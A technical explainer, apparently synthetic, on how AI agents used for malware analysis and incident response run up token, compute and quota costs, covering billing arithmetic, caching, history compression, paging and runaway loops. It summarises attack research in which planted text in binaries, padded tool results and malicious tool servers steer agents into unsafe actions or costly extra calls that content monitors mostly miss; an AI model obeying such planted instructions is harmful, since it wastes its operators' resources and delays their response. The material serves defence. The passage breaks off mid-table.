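# Preventing Resource Exhaustion by AI Agents in Malware Analysis and Incident Response

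## What an analysis agent does and which resources it can use up

Malware analysts find out what a suspicious program does, and incident responders contain a break-in and repair the damage. Both have to read a lot of compiled code, logs, and records that security companies keep on known files and addresses. Security teams now give part of that reading to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. Many of these tools are programs that human analysts already used, and some can run for hours or fill a machine's memory on a single file. An agent can therefore use up money, computing capacity or a shared usage allowance well before it reaches an answer. This can happen because of a bug or because the file's author intended it.

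Google sells such an agent to customers of its threat-intelligence service, and announced its general release in *Agentic General Availability (GA), now accessible from Private Scanning reports* (2026). The product documentation, *Agentic Platform*, describes a chat interface built on the Gemini 3 model, with a separate agent for malware. That agent can look up a file Google already has on record or reverse engineer a new one, which means working out from the compiled program how it behaves. It accepts small Linux programs, and Android apps under 5 MB without heavy obfuscation (code deliberately scrambled to make it hard to read). Analyzing an Android app takes five to ten minutes. The limits on size and obfuscation also limit resource use, whatever Google's reasons for them. In May 2026 Google gave the agent a file system that persists between prompts, so an investigation can now extend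 over several prompts (*Advanced HTA Office Document Analysis*, 2026).

Microsoft introduced an older counterpart as a prototype in August 2025. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an agent that receives a file with no information about its origin or purpose, examines it with decompilers and other tools, and classifies it as malicious or benign.

### The loop

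The model in such a system does not run anything. It takes in text and returns text. Around it sits the host, the ordinary software that sends the model its requests, runs the tools and keeps the history. A session is one run of the agent on one task, and it proceeds in rounds:

1. The host assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the task, and the results of earlier tool calls.
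2. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for instance "decompile the function at this address".
3. The host runs the tool, adds the output to the history and goes back to the first step with a longer context.

The loop ends when the model returns an answer or when the host cuts it off.

A session uses tokens for model calls, and processor time and memory for tool calls. Tokens are the units of text, usually a few characters long, in which providers measure and bill input and output. A token count doesn't include the processor time and memory that tools use. The number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, because each step depends on the model's last output, which depends on what the tools returned. The tools' results depend in turn on a file that an adversary may have written.

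### One file from quarantine to report

Suppose a mail filter holds back a 400 KB Windows program and the host opens a session to decide whether it is malicious and which network addresses to block. (The file and its figures are illustrative.)

The first step is triage, in which the host computes the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) and extracts its structure and any readable text. For a plain program, this takes a second or so of processor time, plus whatever tokens the extracted text adds to the context. Archives are less predictable, since a small one can unpack into a very large amount of data on disk. *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes Google's agent opening ZIP, 7z and RAR files and trying common passwords on the locked ones.

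Next the agent requests decompilation, the translation of machine code back into readable source-like code, commonly with Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering program. The decompiler uses processor time, memory and some disk for its working database. The host then passes the resulting text to the model, which often uses more resources than the decompilation itself. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) cites an experiment in which Udeshi and colleagues had five language models summarise the differences between versions of programs, to find malicious changes in a software supply chain. Each model used between 100 million and 500 million tokens on 104 binaries (compiled programs), or roughly one to five million per binary. Radey and colleagues call that a best case, because the experimenters had already removed every part that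 matched exactly between versions.

In our example, the decompiled code shows that the program erases files after it receives a certain number from the network, but the check involves some arithmetic and the number itself does not appear in the code. Symbolic execution can help find it by analysing the program with unknowns in place of concrete inputs. It uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations, to find which paths are possible. Suppose the code tests whether three times the input plus five equals 26. The engine treats the input as an unknown *x* and splits at the test into two paths, one where 3*x* + 5 = 26 and one where it does not. The solver finds that the first path requires *x* = 7, so 7 is the command that erases files. Each further branch can split every open path again, and this exponential growth, called path explosion, can exhaust a large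 server. The model only sends a short question and receives a number, so a dashboard that shows only tokens would not reveal that the machine was running out of memory. The usual protection on the host is a timeout, which stops the operation after a set time.

The agent then checks the addresses it has found against a reputation service, a database of known malicious files, domains and servers. These services commonly have a rate limit, which caps requests over a short period, and a quota, which caps total use over a longer one, such as a day. If the limit were 4 requests a minute and the quota 500 a day, checking 40 domains would take about ten minutes and use 8% of the daily quota. If the whole team shares the account, this leaves fewer requests for everyone that day.

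Finally, the model writes a report, and an analyst has to read it. Google tells its users to treat the agent's answers as a starting point and to double-check important information. SC Media's *Malware detectable by Microsoft's new Project Ire AI agent* reported that in an early test on nearly 4,000 files, the Project Ire prototype found only about a quarter of the malware, with a false-positive rate of 4%. At that level of performance, a person still has to check a "benign" verdict, and a session with two hundred tool calls leaves much more to check than one with twenty.

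| Step | What it mainly consumes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Processor time, disk for unpacked files, some tokens | The owner of the analysis machine |
| Decompilation | Processor time, memory, disk, then many tokens | The machine's owner; whoever pays the model provider |
| Symbolic execution | Processor time, memory, elapsed time | Other sessions on the same machine; people waiting for the verdict |
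| Reputation lookup | API quota, elapsed time | Everyone who shares the account |
| Report | Tokens, analysts' attention | Whoever pays the model provider; the analyst on duty |

A service contract can change which resources a customer is likely to exhaust. Google sets no quota on licensed customers' use of its agent, so a session that generates a lot of model output does not directly raise their bill. Uploading a file for analysis does count against their quota for Private Scanning, the service that runs files in a closed environment, but Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra point out that looking up a hash does not. A customer of such a service can therefore run out of uploads during an incident, even if token prices are of little concern.

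### Three causes of an expensive session

A fault in the agent or its host can waste resources no matter which file the agent is analyzing. For example, the host may discard an error message, so the model receives an empty result and keeps requesting the same decompilation. Or a tool may return the listing of the entire program when the request was for one function.

Some benign files also take a lot of resources to analyse. A legitimate installer may contain thousands of library functions, all of which look like possible evidence to an agent that has not yet recognised them. Obfuscation doesn't prove that a file is malicious, because, as Radey and colleagues note, commercial closed-source software commonly uses it too.

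An attacker can also deliberately make an input that uses up an agent's resources, either by writing code that is hard for the tools to process or by planting text that steers the model. To test planted text, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, built clean and adversarial versions of 20 small programs and gave the material extracted from them to two language models. The models proposed an unsafe action planted in the program in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and in none of the 40 clean ones. When the interface presented the program's contents strictly as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, the models still made 15 such proposals. The analysis tools worked correctly throughout and extracted what the attacker had planted. An attacker who can choose an agent's next tool call in this way can presumably choose one that uses a lot of resources, although Santos-Grueiro did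 not measure that.

Malware authors have already tried to influence AI analysis. Santos-Grueiro cites a report by SentinelLABS, a security research group, on a macOS implant that carried 3.5 KB of fabricated "system" messages, apparently meant to steer AI-assisted triage away from analysing it. Because the apparent goal was to reduce analysis, this example does not show that malware in circulation deliberately exhausts agents.

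The three causes need different remedies. A fault needs a repair, a file that is demanding but not hostile may deserve more resources, and a hostile file calls for containment and perhaps a human specialist. But all three can produce the same measured resource use while the session is running, so a limit has to work before anyone knows the cause.

### How a small file causes a large effort

An attacker writes a hostile file once, but everyone who receives it has to analyse it separately, and to repeat the analysis for each variant that looks new. The work also multiplies within a session. A few lines of code can generate a huge number of paths for a solver, one request to the agent can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the host may resend earlier results to the model every round.

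An amplification factor is the resource use under attack or failure divided by a stated baseline. For example, if the baseline is an ordinary file that takes 300,000 tokens and six minutes to analyze, a hostile file that takes 9 million tokens and three hours has a factor of 30 for both tokens and time. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the hostile file costs $27 to analyze instead of 90 cents, a difference few companies would notice. Five hundred variants of the file would cost $13,500, which begins to look like denial of wallet, an attack that makes the victim pay for excessive metered use.

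For a single file, though, the three hours matter far more than the $27. During an incident, people wait for the verdict before they disconnect a machine or block an address, and a verdict that arrives after the intruder has moved on is of little use. An attacker can therefore gain time without exhausting anyone's budget. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks that force models into disproportionate computation, lists cost among the harms, along with higher latency and unstable availability for users, overloaded servers, and throttling by the service. A session that monopolizes a shared machine or account can also delay the analysis of a more urgent file.

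### How MITRE and OWASP classify the problem

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. Its *Cost Harvesting* family (AML.T0034) covers attacks that drive a victim's AI service beyond its normal operating capacity to raise its cost. MITRE distinguishes this from resource hijacking, where the attacker takes computing power for personal use. One entry in the family covers floods of queries that each need little computation, and another covers small numbers of queries that each need a lot. *Resource-Intensive Queries* adds that the second kind may be harder to detect and block than a flood.

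The MITRE ATLAS entry closest to malware analysis is *Agentic Resource Consumption* (AML.T0034.002). It covers attackers who push an agent into computationally intensive tool calls, for example by planting instructions to search the internet for something available locally or to repeat a task a thousand times. It also covers loops in which the agent keeps delegating new tasks to itself. The entry fits hostile binaries well, but not perfectly. A program that contains no instructions, only arithmetic that ties up a solver, can trigger the same kind of tool calls. Its author may also care only about avoiding detection, whereas MITRE defines the parent technique by an intent to raise costs. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it does not cover bugs or harmless files that take a lot of computation to analyze.

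The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) focuses instead on the weakness in the application. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes an application that lets users run a model excessively and without control, which can lead to denial of wallet, among other consequences. This category suits all three causes better because a missing limit is a weakness whether a bug, a large installer or an attacker exposes it. It is also broader than needed here, since it includes the theft of a model through repeated queries.

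Some of OWASP's advice, such as timeouts and a cap on total actions, applies directly to analysis agents. Its recommendation to limit requests per source fits less well, because the attacker who wrote a malicious file never contacts the model provider. Every request comes from the security team's own agent, under the team's valid account.

OWASP (2026) replaced that edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications in August 2026. Unbounded consumption, previously tenth, is now sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. The rank mostly reflects expert judgement. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security-testing company Citadelo, the community's vote still counts for most of the new ranking and recorded incidents count for 25%. Citadelo links the risk to reasoning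 models, which cost more per request, and to agents that turn one request into many operations. It concludes that limiting the size or number of requests is not enough by itself, and that applications also need token-based cost controls and a hard cap on spending.

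## How tool output drives up the cost of a session

The provider bills most tool results many times, because the host sends the whole history with every call and all of it counts as input. A function that the agent decompiled in its third call is still part of the input in its thirtieth. Some providers offer to store the conversation so that the host sends only what is new, but this doesn't lower the number of tokens billed. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that it bills all previous input tokens in a stored chain of responses as input. Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*, has a similar rule for web search results, which count as input again in later turns.

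### Why the total grows with the square of the number of calls

Suppose the first call contains *P* tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task, and each tool call returns *T* tokens. The first model call then has an input of *P*, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and the *N*th *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*. Over the whole session the provider processes *P* a total of *N* times. It processes *T* a total of 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1) times, which adds up to *N*(*N* − 1)/2. So:

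cumulative input = *N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

This leaves out the model's own output, which also stays in the history, and it treats all results as equally long.

An illustrative session has *P* = 4,000 and *T* = 5,000. An initial prompt of 4,000 tokens is modest, since it includes the tool descriptions, and Anthropic's toolset for operating a computer alone adds about 4,500 tokens. After 40 calls the provider has processed 4.06 million input tokens, although the model has read only 195,000 tokens of distinct tool output. After 80 calls the provider has processed 16.1 million, so doubling the number of calls makes the session cost about four times as much.

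A large result adds more tokens to a session the earlier it arrives, because every later call includes it. In a 40-call session, a 70,000-token listing adds 2.7 million tokens if it arrives after the first call, since 39 calls follow, and 350,000 if it arrives after the 35th. Splitting the work into two separate sessions of 40 calls also reduces the total to 8.1 million tokens, half as many as one session of 80 calls, though neither session has the evidence from the other.

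The context window limits how much text a model accepts in one call, but it does not protect against any of this. A window of a million tokens has room for 200 calls of this kind, and by then the session has processed about 100 million tokens.

### What the tokens cost, and what caching changes

Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-priced model, costs $2 per million input tokens. At that price, input costs $8.12 for the 40-call session and $32.24 for the 80-call session. Some providers charge more for long prompts. OpenAI lists its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens, but prompts of more than 272,000 tokens cost twice the normal rate, according to the model's reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The example session's prompt exceeds that length at the 55th call, which raises the input cost of 80 calls from $161 to at least $249.

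These figures assume the provider processes every prompt from scratch. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the processed form of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This suits agents because each call usually repeats the last one and adds a result at the end. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store new text for five minutes, twice the normal price to store it for an hour, and 5% of the normal price to read it from the cache.

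| Input cost of the example session on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40 calls | 80 calls |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | $8.12 | $32.24 |
| Five-minute cache, always still valid | $0.88 | $2.57 |
| One-hour cache, always still valid | $1.18 | $3.17 |
| Five-minute cache, expired before every call | $10.15 | $40.30 |

Caching cuts the quadratic part of the bill by a factor of twenty but doesn't remove it. It also makes the cost depend on how long the tools take, which is a problem in malware analysis because some tools are slow. If a symbolic execution run takes six minutes, the five-minute cache expires before the result reaches the model. In the example, the fortieth call costs about 3 cents with a valid cache and 50 cents without one. The one-hour cache costs slightly more when the five-minute cache would not have expired, but it is probably the better choice for an agent with slow tools.

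A host can also request caching and get little of it. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that exploit repeated billing, measured the effect of caching in 20 sessions on each of two providers. On Mistral Small 4, 58% of the input tokens came from the cache, which halved the cost. On gpt-oss-120b, served by Groq, 2% came from the cache, which saved less than 1%. An estimate that assumes perfect caching can therefore be too low by a factor of about nine, which is the gap between the first two rows of the table at 40 calls.

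Some security teams run the model on their own hardware to keep samples on site. They don't pay per token, but they have to wait while the model processes long prompts. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, timed a small Qwen model on a laptop graphics card. A prompt of about 65,000 tokens took 48 seconds to process from scratch and 0.2 seconds from the cache. A production server would be much faster in both cases. But the cache takes up memory, about 1.9 GB for one 64,000-token context on this small model, so parallel sessions on a shared machine compete for memory.

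### Decompiler listings, disassembly and logs

*Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) gives the size of Ghidra's output for a collection of benign and malicious programs, which can be used to estimate *T* in practice. The medians for the two classes are about 11 and 13 kB, and the longest listing is 280 kB. At about four bytes per token, the ratio implied by Anthropic's examples for web pages, a typical listing would be about 3,000 tokens and the longest 70,000, though code may well need more tokens per kilobyte than prose.

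Many programs are far larger. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) measured 4,000 real-world binaries in *Humans vs. Machines* and found that the complete decompiled code exceeded a million-token context for 1.9% to 39.1% of them, depending on the group. Disassembly, a direct transcription of the machine instructions, needed about twice as many tokens as decompiled code. If decompilation fails and an agent falls back on disassembly, *T* should roughly double.

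Agents rarely need the complete program, but the good ones fetch a lot of it. Doria and colleagues gave nine models two small reverse-engineering challenges through IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler and decompiler. The best three (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) understood the programs about as well as the top human analysts. The humans kept going back to functions they had already seen, while the strong agents jumped around the program, collected code broadly and seldom looked at the same function twice. Doria and colleagues call this "greedy fetching". An agent can work like this because everything it has fetched stays in its context, but that code adds to the cost of every later call.

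The choice of decompiler also affects cost. When the agents in this experiment received code that was easier to interpret, they fetched less of it and understood the program just as well. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) compares decompilers by having language models evaluate their output and repair it until it compiles. Costs were lowest with output from IDA and higher with output from Angr, a binary-analysis framework. RetDec, a free decompiler, often produced too much text to fit in the model's context.

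Whoever writes a file largely controls how long the tool output is. Extra functions, unrolled loops and large tables of constants all lengthen a listing without changing what the program does, and they can be added without knowing anything about the agent. An intruder can lengthen logs in a similar way. Web servers record the address a visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser reports, and login services often record the user name someone typed, so an outsider can write long text into all of these. An intruder can also add rows. In an illustrative case, a script fails to log in 5,000 times and each failure produces a 60-token row, so a query for failed logins returns 300,000 tokens. If the result arrives after the tenth of 40 calls, the 30 later calls process 9 million extra tokens, which costs $18 on Sonnet 5.5 without caching. This can happen without anyone intending it, because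 password-guessing scripts fill logs with failed logins every day.

### An attack through tool results

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker drives up the cost deliberately. In their scenario, the attacker operates a remote tool that the agent already has permission to use, such as a document search. The tool answers an ordinary request with a valid, plausible result, but pads it and suggests another call. The host keeps the result, so the padding adds to the cost of every later call. The attacker needs no password or access to the victim's machine.

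The attack has six versions. The simplest returns the same kind of padding every time, in blocks of 400 to 1,000 tokens, each shorter than a typical decompiler listing. Others change the format, spread the requests over several tools, or start small and grow later in the session. One makes the model write long answers, and one adjusts the padding according to whether the agent keeps calling. The core experiment consisted of 243 sessions, both attacks and benign comparisons, on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B. Several of these date from 2024, and current models may behave differently.

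The headline result is an amplification factor of 14,293, from a session on Mistral-Large, measured against the input of that session's own first call. This baseline is unusual because ordinary sessions exceed it too. The example session above has no attacker, yet its cumulative input is 1,015 times that of its first call after 40 calls and 4,030 times after 80. The factor also rises when the first prompt is shorter. With an initial prompt of 200 tokens instead of 4,000, the 40-call session would have a factor of about 19,500 and cost slightly less. Zhang and colleagues opened each session with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, which helps keep the baseline small.

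A comparison with benign sessions is more informative. On Mistral-Large, the median factor was 24 for benign sessions and 4,337 for sessions under the simplest attack, about 180 times as high.

The increase looks smaller in dollars. Zhang and colleagues could calculate list prices for 69 attack sessions and nine benign ones. The attack sessions averaged 82 cents and reached $3.40, while the most expensive benign session came to 2.5 cents. The ratio is more alarming than the price because the starting amount costs almost nothing. If a first call has 100 tokens, 14,293 times that is 1.4 million tokens, or less than $3 on Sonnet 5.5. A benign 40-call session that reads decompiler output can cost more than the worst attack in the experiment. As with the 500 variants in the earlier example, the large expense comes from repetition. A thousand attack sessions a day could cost up to $3,400, and an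 alarm that checks only for single expensive sessions might miss them.

The padding alone does relatively little damage. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine sessions under the simplest attack ended within two turns, and their median factor was slightly below that of benign sessions. In a separate test on Groq and Mistral, Zhang and colleagues compared attacked and benign sessions that completed the same four tool calls, and the attack raised the cost by only 25% and 31%. The large factors come from sessions in which the model repeatedly accepts the suggestion to continue.

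Zhang and colleagues did not test decompilers or malware, but a padded listing from a hostile file adds to the bill in the same way as a padded search result, because the host retains both. However, the attacker can't change a file after sending it, whereas a remote tool can detect whether the agent is still calling it and adjust its next response. A third-party threat-intelligence tool is therefore closer to the scenario in the experiment than a malicious program is.

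### Keeping, deleting or compressing the history

If old tool results drive up the cost, the host could remove them. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 144 planned sessions on one model each from Groq and Mistral. They compared three ways of handling earlier results: keeping them in full, replacing each with a note of its source, and compressing them into short lists of facts. When the host replaced earlier results with notes, it kept the newest result intact. A fixed program wrote the lists of facts, so compression needed no extra model call.

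They used two kinds of task. In the first, each new result repeated the facts found so far, so the agent could afford to lose the old ones. On these tasks, keeping everything cost 36% more than deletion on Mistral and 22% more on Groq. Compared with compression, it cost 30% and 21% more. In the second kind, each step supplied a record that the agent needed at the end. Deletion was disastrous here:

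| Treatment of earlier results | Tasks solved when the agent needed them (per provider) |
|---|---|
| Keep in full | At least 10 of 12 |
| Delete | 2 of 12 |
| Compress | 10 of 12 on one provider, 11 of 12 on the other |

Malware analysis is mostly the second kind of task. The agent sees a constant in one function, a decryption routine in another and an encrypted string in a third, and it needs all three to recover a network address.

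On the first kind of task, deletion and compression cost about 17–26% less than keeping everything, a saving of about a hundredth of a cent per session. This is less than the quadratic formula would suggest because the sessions were short and the costs already included any caching discount. Longer sessions save more. In the 40-call example, suppose the host keeps the newest result whole and cuts each older one from 5,000 tokens to 300. Cumulative input falls from 4.06 million tokens to about 580,000, and the uncached cost on Sonnet 5.5 falls from $8.12 to $1.15. With perfect caching, the cost falls only from 88 cents to about 56, because the old text was already cheap and the host still pays to store each new result.

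Compression can also reduce the savings from caching. Caching requires the prompt to begin with exactly the same text as before, so a change to an old result forces the provider to process everything after it again. A host that rewrites its whole history at every call may lose more in cache discounts than it saves by sending fewer tokens. It is better to compress each result once, soon after it arrives, and then leave the summary unchanged.

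Compression worked in this experiment only because the fixed program could identify the facts that mattered. Lu and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model questions about 100 legal contracts and found that compressing the irrelevant parts, even to half their length, hardly changed the quality of its answers. But replacing the passage that contained the answer with a summary of equal length lowered the quality score by 0.21, almost as much as replacing it with unrelated text (0.22). In 100 synthetic agent transcripts, deleting any single early observation reduced the success rate from 100% to 1% or less, though every observation in these transcripts was necessary, which is not true of real investigations. A host has to decide what to shorten before anyone knows where the answer is, and malware authors try to make the relevant code look irrelevant.

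### Paging, storage outside the context and fixed extraction rules

A host can limit a large result before the model sees it in three main ways, and each can lose evidence.

With **paging**, the tool returns one part of the result, such as one function or the first hundred log rows, and the agent requests more if needed. This limits *T* but tends to raise *N*. With the same 4,000-token initial prompt as before, reading a 50,000-token listing in one piece takes two model calls and 58,000 input tokens. Reading it in ten pages takes eleven calls and 319,000 input tokens if the host keeps every page. Paging saves money only when the agent stops early or the host removes old pages. The host should also count the pages itself, because a malicious tool can always offer another one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a malicious search tool returns partial matches with an instruction to continue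 on page 2.

An agent may miss evidence because it never opens the page that contains it. An attacker can put a few hundred irrelevant functions before the one that matters. Even an agent that opens every page may miss something if it analyzes each page separately. Radey and colleagues point out that it then loses control flows that run through the whole program and definitions outside the current part. Pages that follow function boundaries and list callers and callees preserve more of this context than pages cut at a fixed length.

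A host can also **store the full output outside the context**. Microsoft does this in TokenOps, a system for tracking and limiting the cost of agent runs. When a tool returns an oversized result, TokenOps stores it and gives the model a short reference instead. Microsoft reports only the combined savings from all of the system's policies, so this policy's contribution is unclear. In malware analysis, the agent could search the stored listing for a function name or read a range of lines, and a human analyst could check the complete evidence later. But the agent finds only what it thinks to look for. For example, a search for "http" misses an address that the program assembles one character at a time, and the model may have no reason to suspect that the address is there.

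**Extracting facts by fixed rules** usually uses the fewest tokens. An ordinary program searches the result and passes on what the rules cover, such as network addresses, file paths, imported system functions and timestamps. A model could write a better summary, but that would require another call, and text planted in the file could influence the model, as happened to the models in Santos-Grueiro's experiment. Fixed rules don't follow instructions in the text they process, but they miss everything their author did not foresee. In the earlier example of a program that erases files when it receives the number 7, a rule that keeps addresses and function names would discard the arithmetic check, which is the only clue to the command. Rules can also extract too much. A file that contains ten thousand fake domain names yields ten thousand "facts", so the extracted list needs its own length limit.

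These methods work best together. The host can store the original with its hash, give the model the extracted facts and their positions in the original, and let it open pages around any position that looks interesting. If the host leaves out something important, the agent can then retrieve it with an extra call, provided it realizes that something is missing. So the host should attach a count to every shortened result, such as "200 of 4,812 rows". Without the count, an agent that has seen 4% of a log may report that the intruder contacted no other machines.

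## Finding and stopping runaway loops

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop, called a runaway loop here, as a feedback path in an agent's software that repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound. A state-growing action lengthens the history or other stored data. A large number of tool calls doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is stuck. A session of 300 calls is productive if each one reads a different function of a large program, and it ends when there are no functions left. But if all 300 calls request the same failing decompilation, nothing in the task will ever end the session.

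An agent is bounded if a limit, such as 500 calls, covers everything it does, regardless of how long it runs. Without a limit, it is unbounded even if it has always stopped so far. A bounded agent can still use all 500 calls on one failed request, so the host must also detect during the session when calls stop producing anything new.

### Why agents don't stop

Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 runaway loops in open-source agent projects. All of them lacked a strong bound, but the causes that kept them running varied, and a single loop can have several.

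Some tasks, such as "Analyse this file thoroughly", have no testable completion condition, so neither the model nor the host can determine when the work is done. If the task is instead "list the addresses used by every function that opens a network connection", the host can at least check the answer against the list of such functions. In 23 of the 68 cases, the code itself had no exit from the loop.

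In 26 cases, the model's output determined whether the loop continued. Bisheng, one of the affected projects, keeps calling the model as long as the latest reply contains a web search request, and adds each search result to the history. The loop usually ends because the model eventually returns a reply without a search request, but the code has no other way to stop it.

Errors are another common cause, and seventeen of the loops were retries without a limit. LiteRAG's planner prompts the model for a plan until it gets one it can parse, and discards the parser's error message each time. When the model returns an empty reply, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds a request for a real output to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Automatic retries after a rate-limit error can run away in the same way.

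An agent can also get stuck polling a slow job, repeatedly checking whether it has finished. Each check is a model call that resends the whole history, so waiting is expensive. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens of context that checks a ten-minute job every 15 seconds would make 40 calls and use 4 million input tokens. That would cost $8 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 without caching.

Agents that hand work to each other can keep doing so indefinitely. A triage agent might pass an unclear file to a reverse-engineering agent, which sends it back with a request for more background. Fourteen of the 68 loops were conversations between several agents with no limit on the number of turns. A turn limit inside each agent doesn't stop this kind of loop if the count resets at every handoff.

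Shortening old tool results, as the previous section recommended, can also contribute to loops, because an agent may repeat a call if the record of it is gone. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CodeGym, a collection of tasks that take many tool calls. It counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier call with the same arguments and got the same result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when it had to summarise everything beyond 4,096 tokens. In a separate test on 300 histories, the model repeated the most recent call 48.8% of the time when only that call and its result were removed, compared with 3.3% when they were left in.

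An analysis agent would have far more room than 4,096 tokens, so these rates don't transfer directly. But the effect also appears in larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped the least of the three Gemini models when it had its full history, but summarisation increased its loop rate by a factor of 2.9. Asking the model to keep better notes hardly helped. Qwen3-8B still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs when its summaries listed the actions already taken. The host should therefore keep its own list of executed calls and check new requests against it.

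Runs that loop also fail more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Hard tasks probably cause some of both the looping and the failures, so loops don't account for the whole gap.

### Searching the code for missing bounds

Hou and colleagues found their 68 cases with IAL-Scan, a program that analyzes an agent's source code without running it. It translates code written for eight agent frameworks into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits, then builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others. The graph includes links that exist only in a framework's configuration, such as a handoff between agents. IAL-Scan then looks for reachable cycles that contain a step that is resource-intensive or makes the agent's state grow, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't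 count as a limit. Finally, GPT-5.5 reviews the candidates and discards those that turn out to be bounded or harmless.

IAL-Scan produced 74 reports from 6,549 Python projects on GitHub. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The loops in the other six reports did have a limit, but in a place where IAL-Scan failed to recognise it.

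The number of loops the program missed is harder to determine. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 search a subset of 264 projects in two simpler ways, and checked the 239 places that only these searches reported. Seven were real, so there were at least 75 loops, and all the methods may have missed others. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, which is best read as a minimum. The review also established only that a loop could run without limit, not that one ever had.

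The final GPT-5.5 stage is the least reliable part. Hou and colleagues ran the analysis three times, and its reports included 68, 64 and 60 confirmed loops. Without that stage, the program reported 340 candidates in the 264 projects, including all 68 real loops. That would be too many false alarms for a survey of thousands of projects, but it averages only 1.3 candidates per project, so a team checking its own agent can read them by hand and skip the last stage.

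IAL-Scan is designed to exclude cases where an agent makes no progress for reasons that don't show in the code. An attacker can create such a case from outside.

### A tool server that keeps asking for another step

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built malicious versions of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The modified server presents its tool as a procedure with numbered stages and requires a long list in a fixed format with each call. It acknowledges each stage and requests the next, and if the model shortens the list, it requests the list again. After the last stage it returns the genuine result, so the agent completes its task. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the extra text was padding in the tool results, whereas here the model writes most of it.

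The experiment covered six models and two sets of tasks that normally need a single tool. The table gives the results for one set, the 203 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The amplification factor is measured against the same task with the unmodified server.

| Model | Output tokens per task, normal server | Output tokens per task, malicious server | Amplification factor | Tasks solved, normal server | Attack worked and task solved |
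|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% | 82.7% |

Mistral Large had the largest increase, a factor of 658, even though it produced the fewest tokens of all the models under attack. Its factor is so high because it normally answers in 87 tokens. The totals under attack differ much less than the factors, ranging from 57,000 to 90,000 tokens. The smallest factor in either set of tasks was 65.5, for Seed-32B on the set not shown in the table.

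Runaway loops also slow other work on the same hardware. Zhou and colleagues ran the models on a server with eight H200 graphics processors and measured the throughput of a separate, harmless workload running at the same time. It fell by about half on average. In the test with Seed-32B on a different set of tasks, it fell from 4,001 to 1,417 tokens per second. If a security team runs its own model, one poisoned session could delay every other analysis on the machine.

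Three monitors each flagged less than 3% of the attacks. One was a prompt that asked the model whether it should abort suspicious behaviour. The other two, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, are models trained to recognise unsafe content, and they read the entire session. The sessions contained no unsafe content, so the failure of these two models is little evidence against monitors that measure resource use. A host with a record of normal usage should easily detect when a task that normally takes one tool call takes several and produces tens of thousands of tokens. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the damage, although the attack used up much of what they allowed.

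Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 in a simulator with prepared tool results. Newer models may stop calling such a server sooner.

### Waiting for a status that never settles

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tool can keep an agent busy without giving any false or manipulative replies. The attacker is a customer of an online business service whose provider pays for the agent. The customer supplies a tool that truthfully reports whether a background job has finished, and adds a sentence to an ordinary request asking the agent to confirm that the job has finished before it stops. Neither the tool nor the request looks suspicious, and five commercial or open-source scanners raised no alert on any of 22 such tools.

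In one test, Qwen3.8-27B had to create a channel in a team workspace, post a message and confirm that the staff directory had synchronised. Yu and colleagues varied only what happened in the background:

| Background job | Total calls | Status checks | End of session |
|---|---|---|---|
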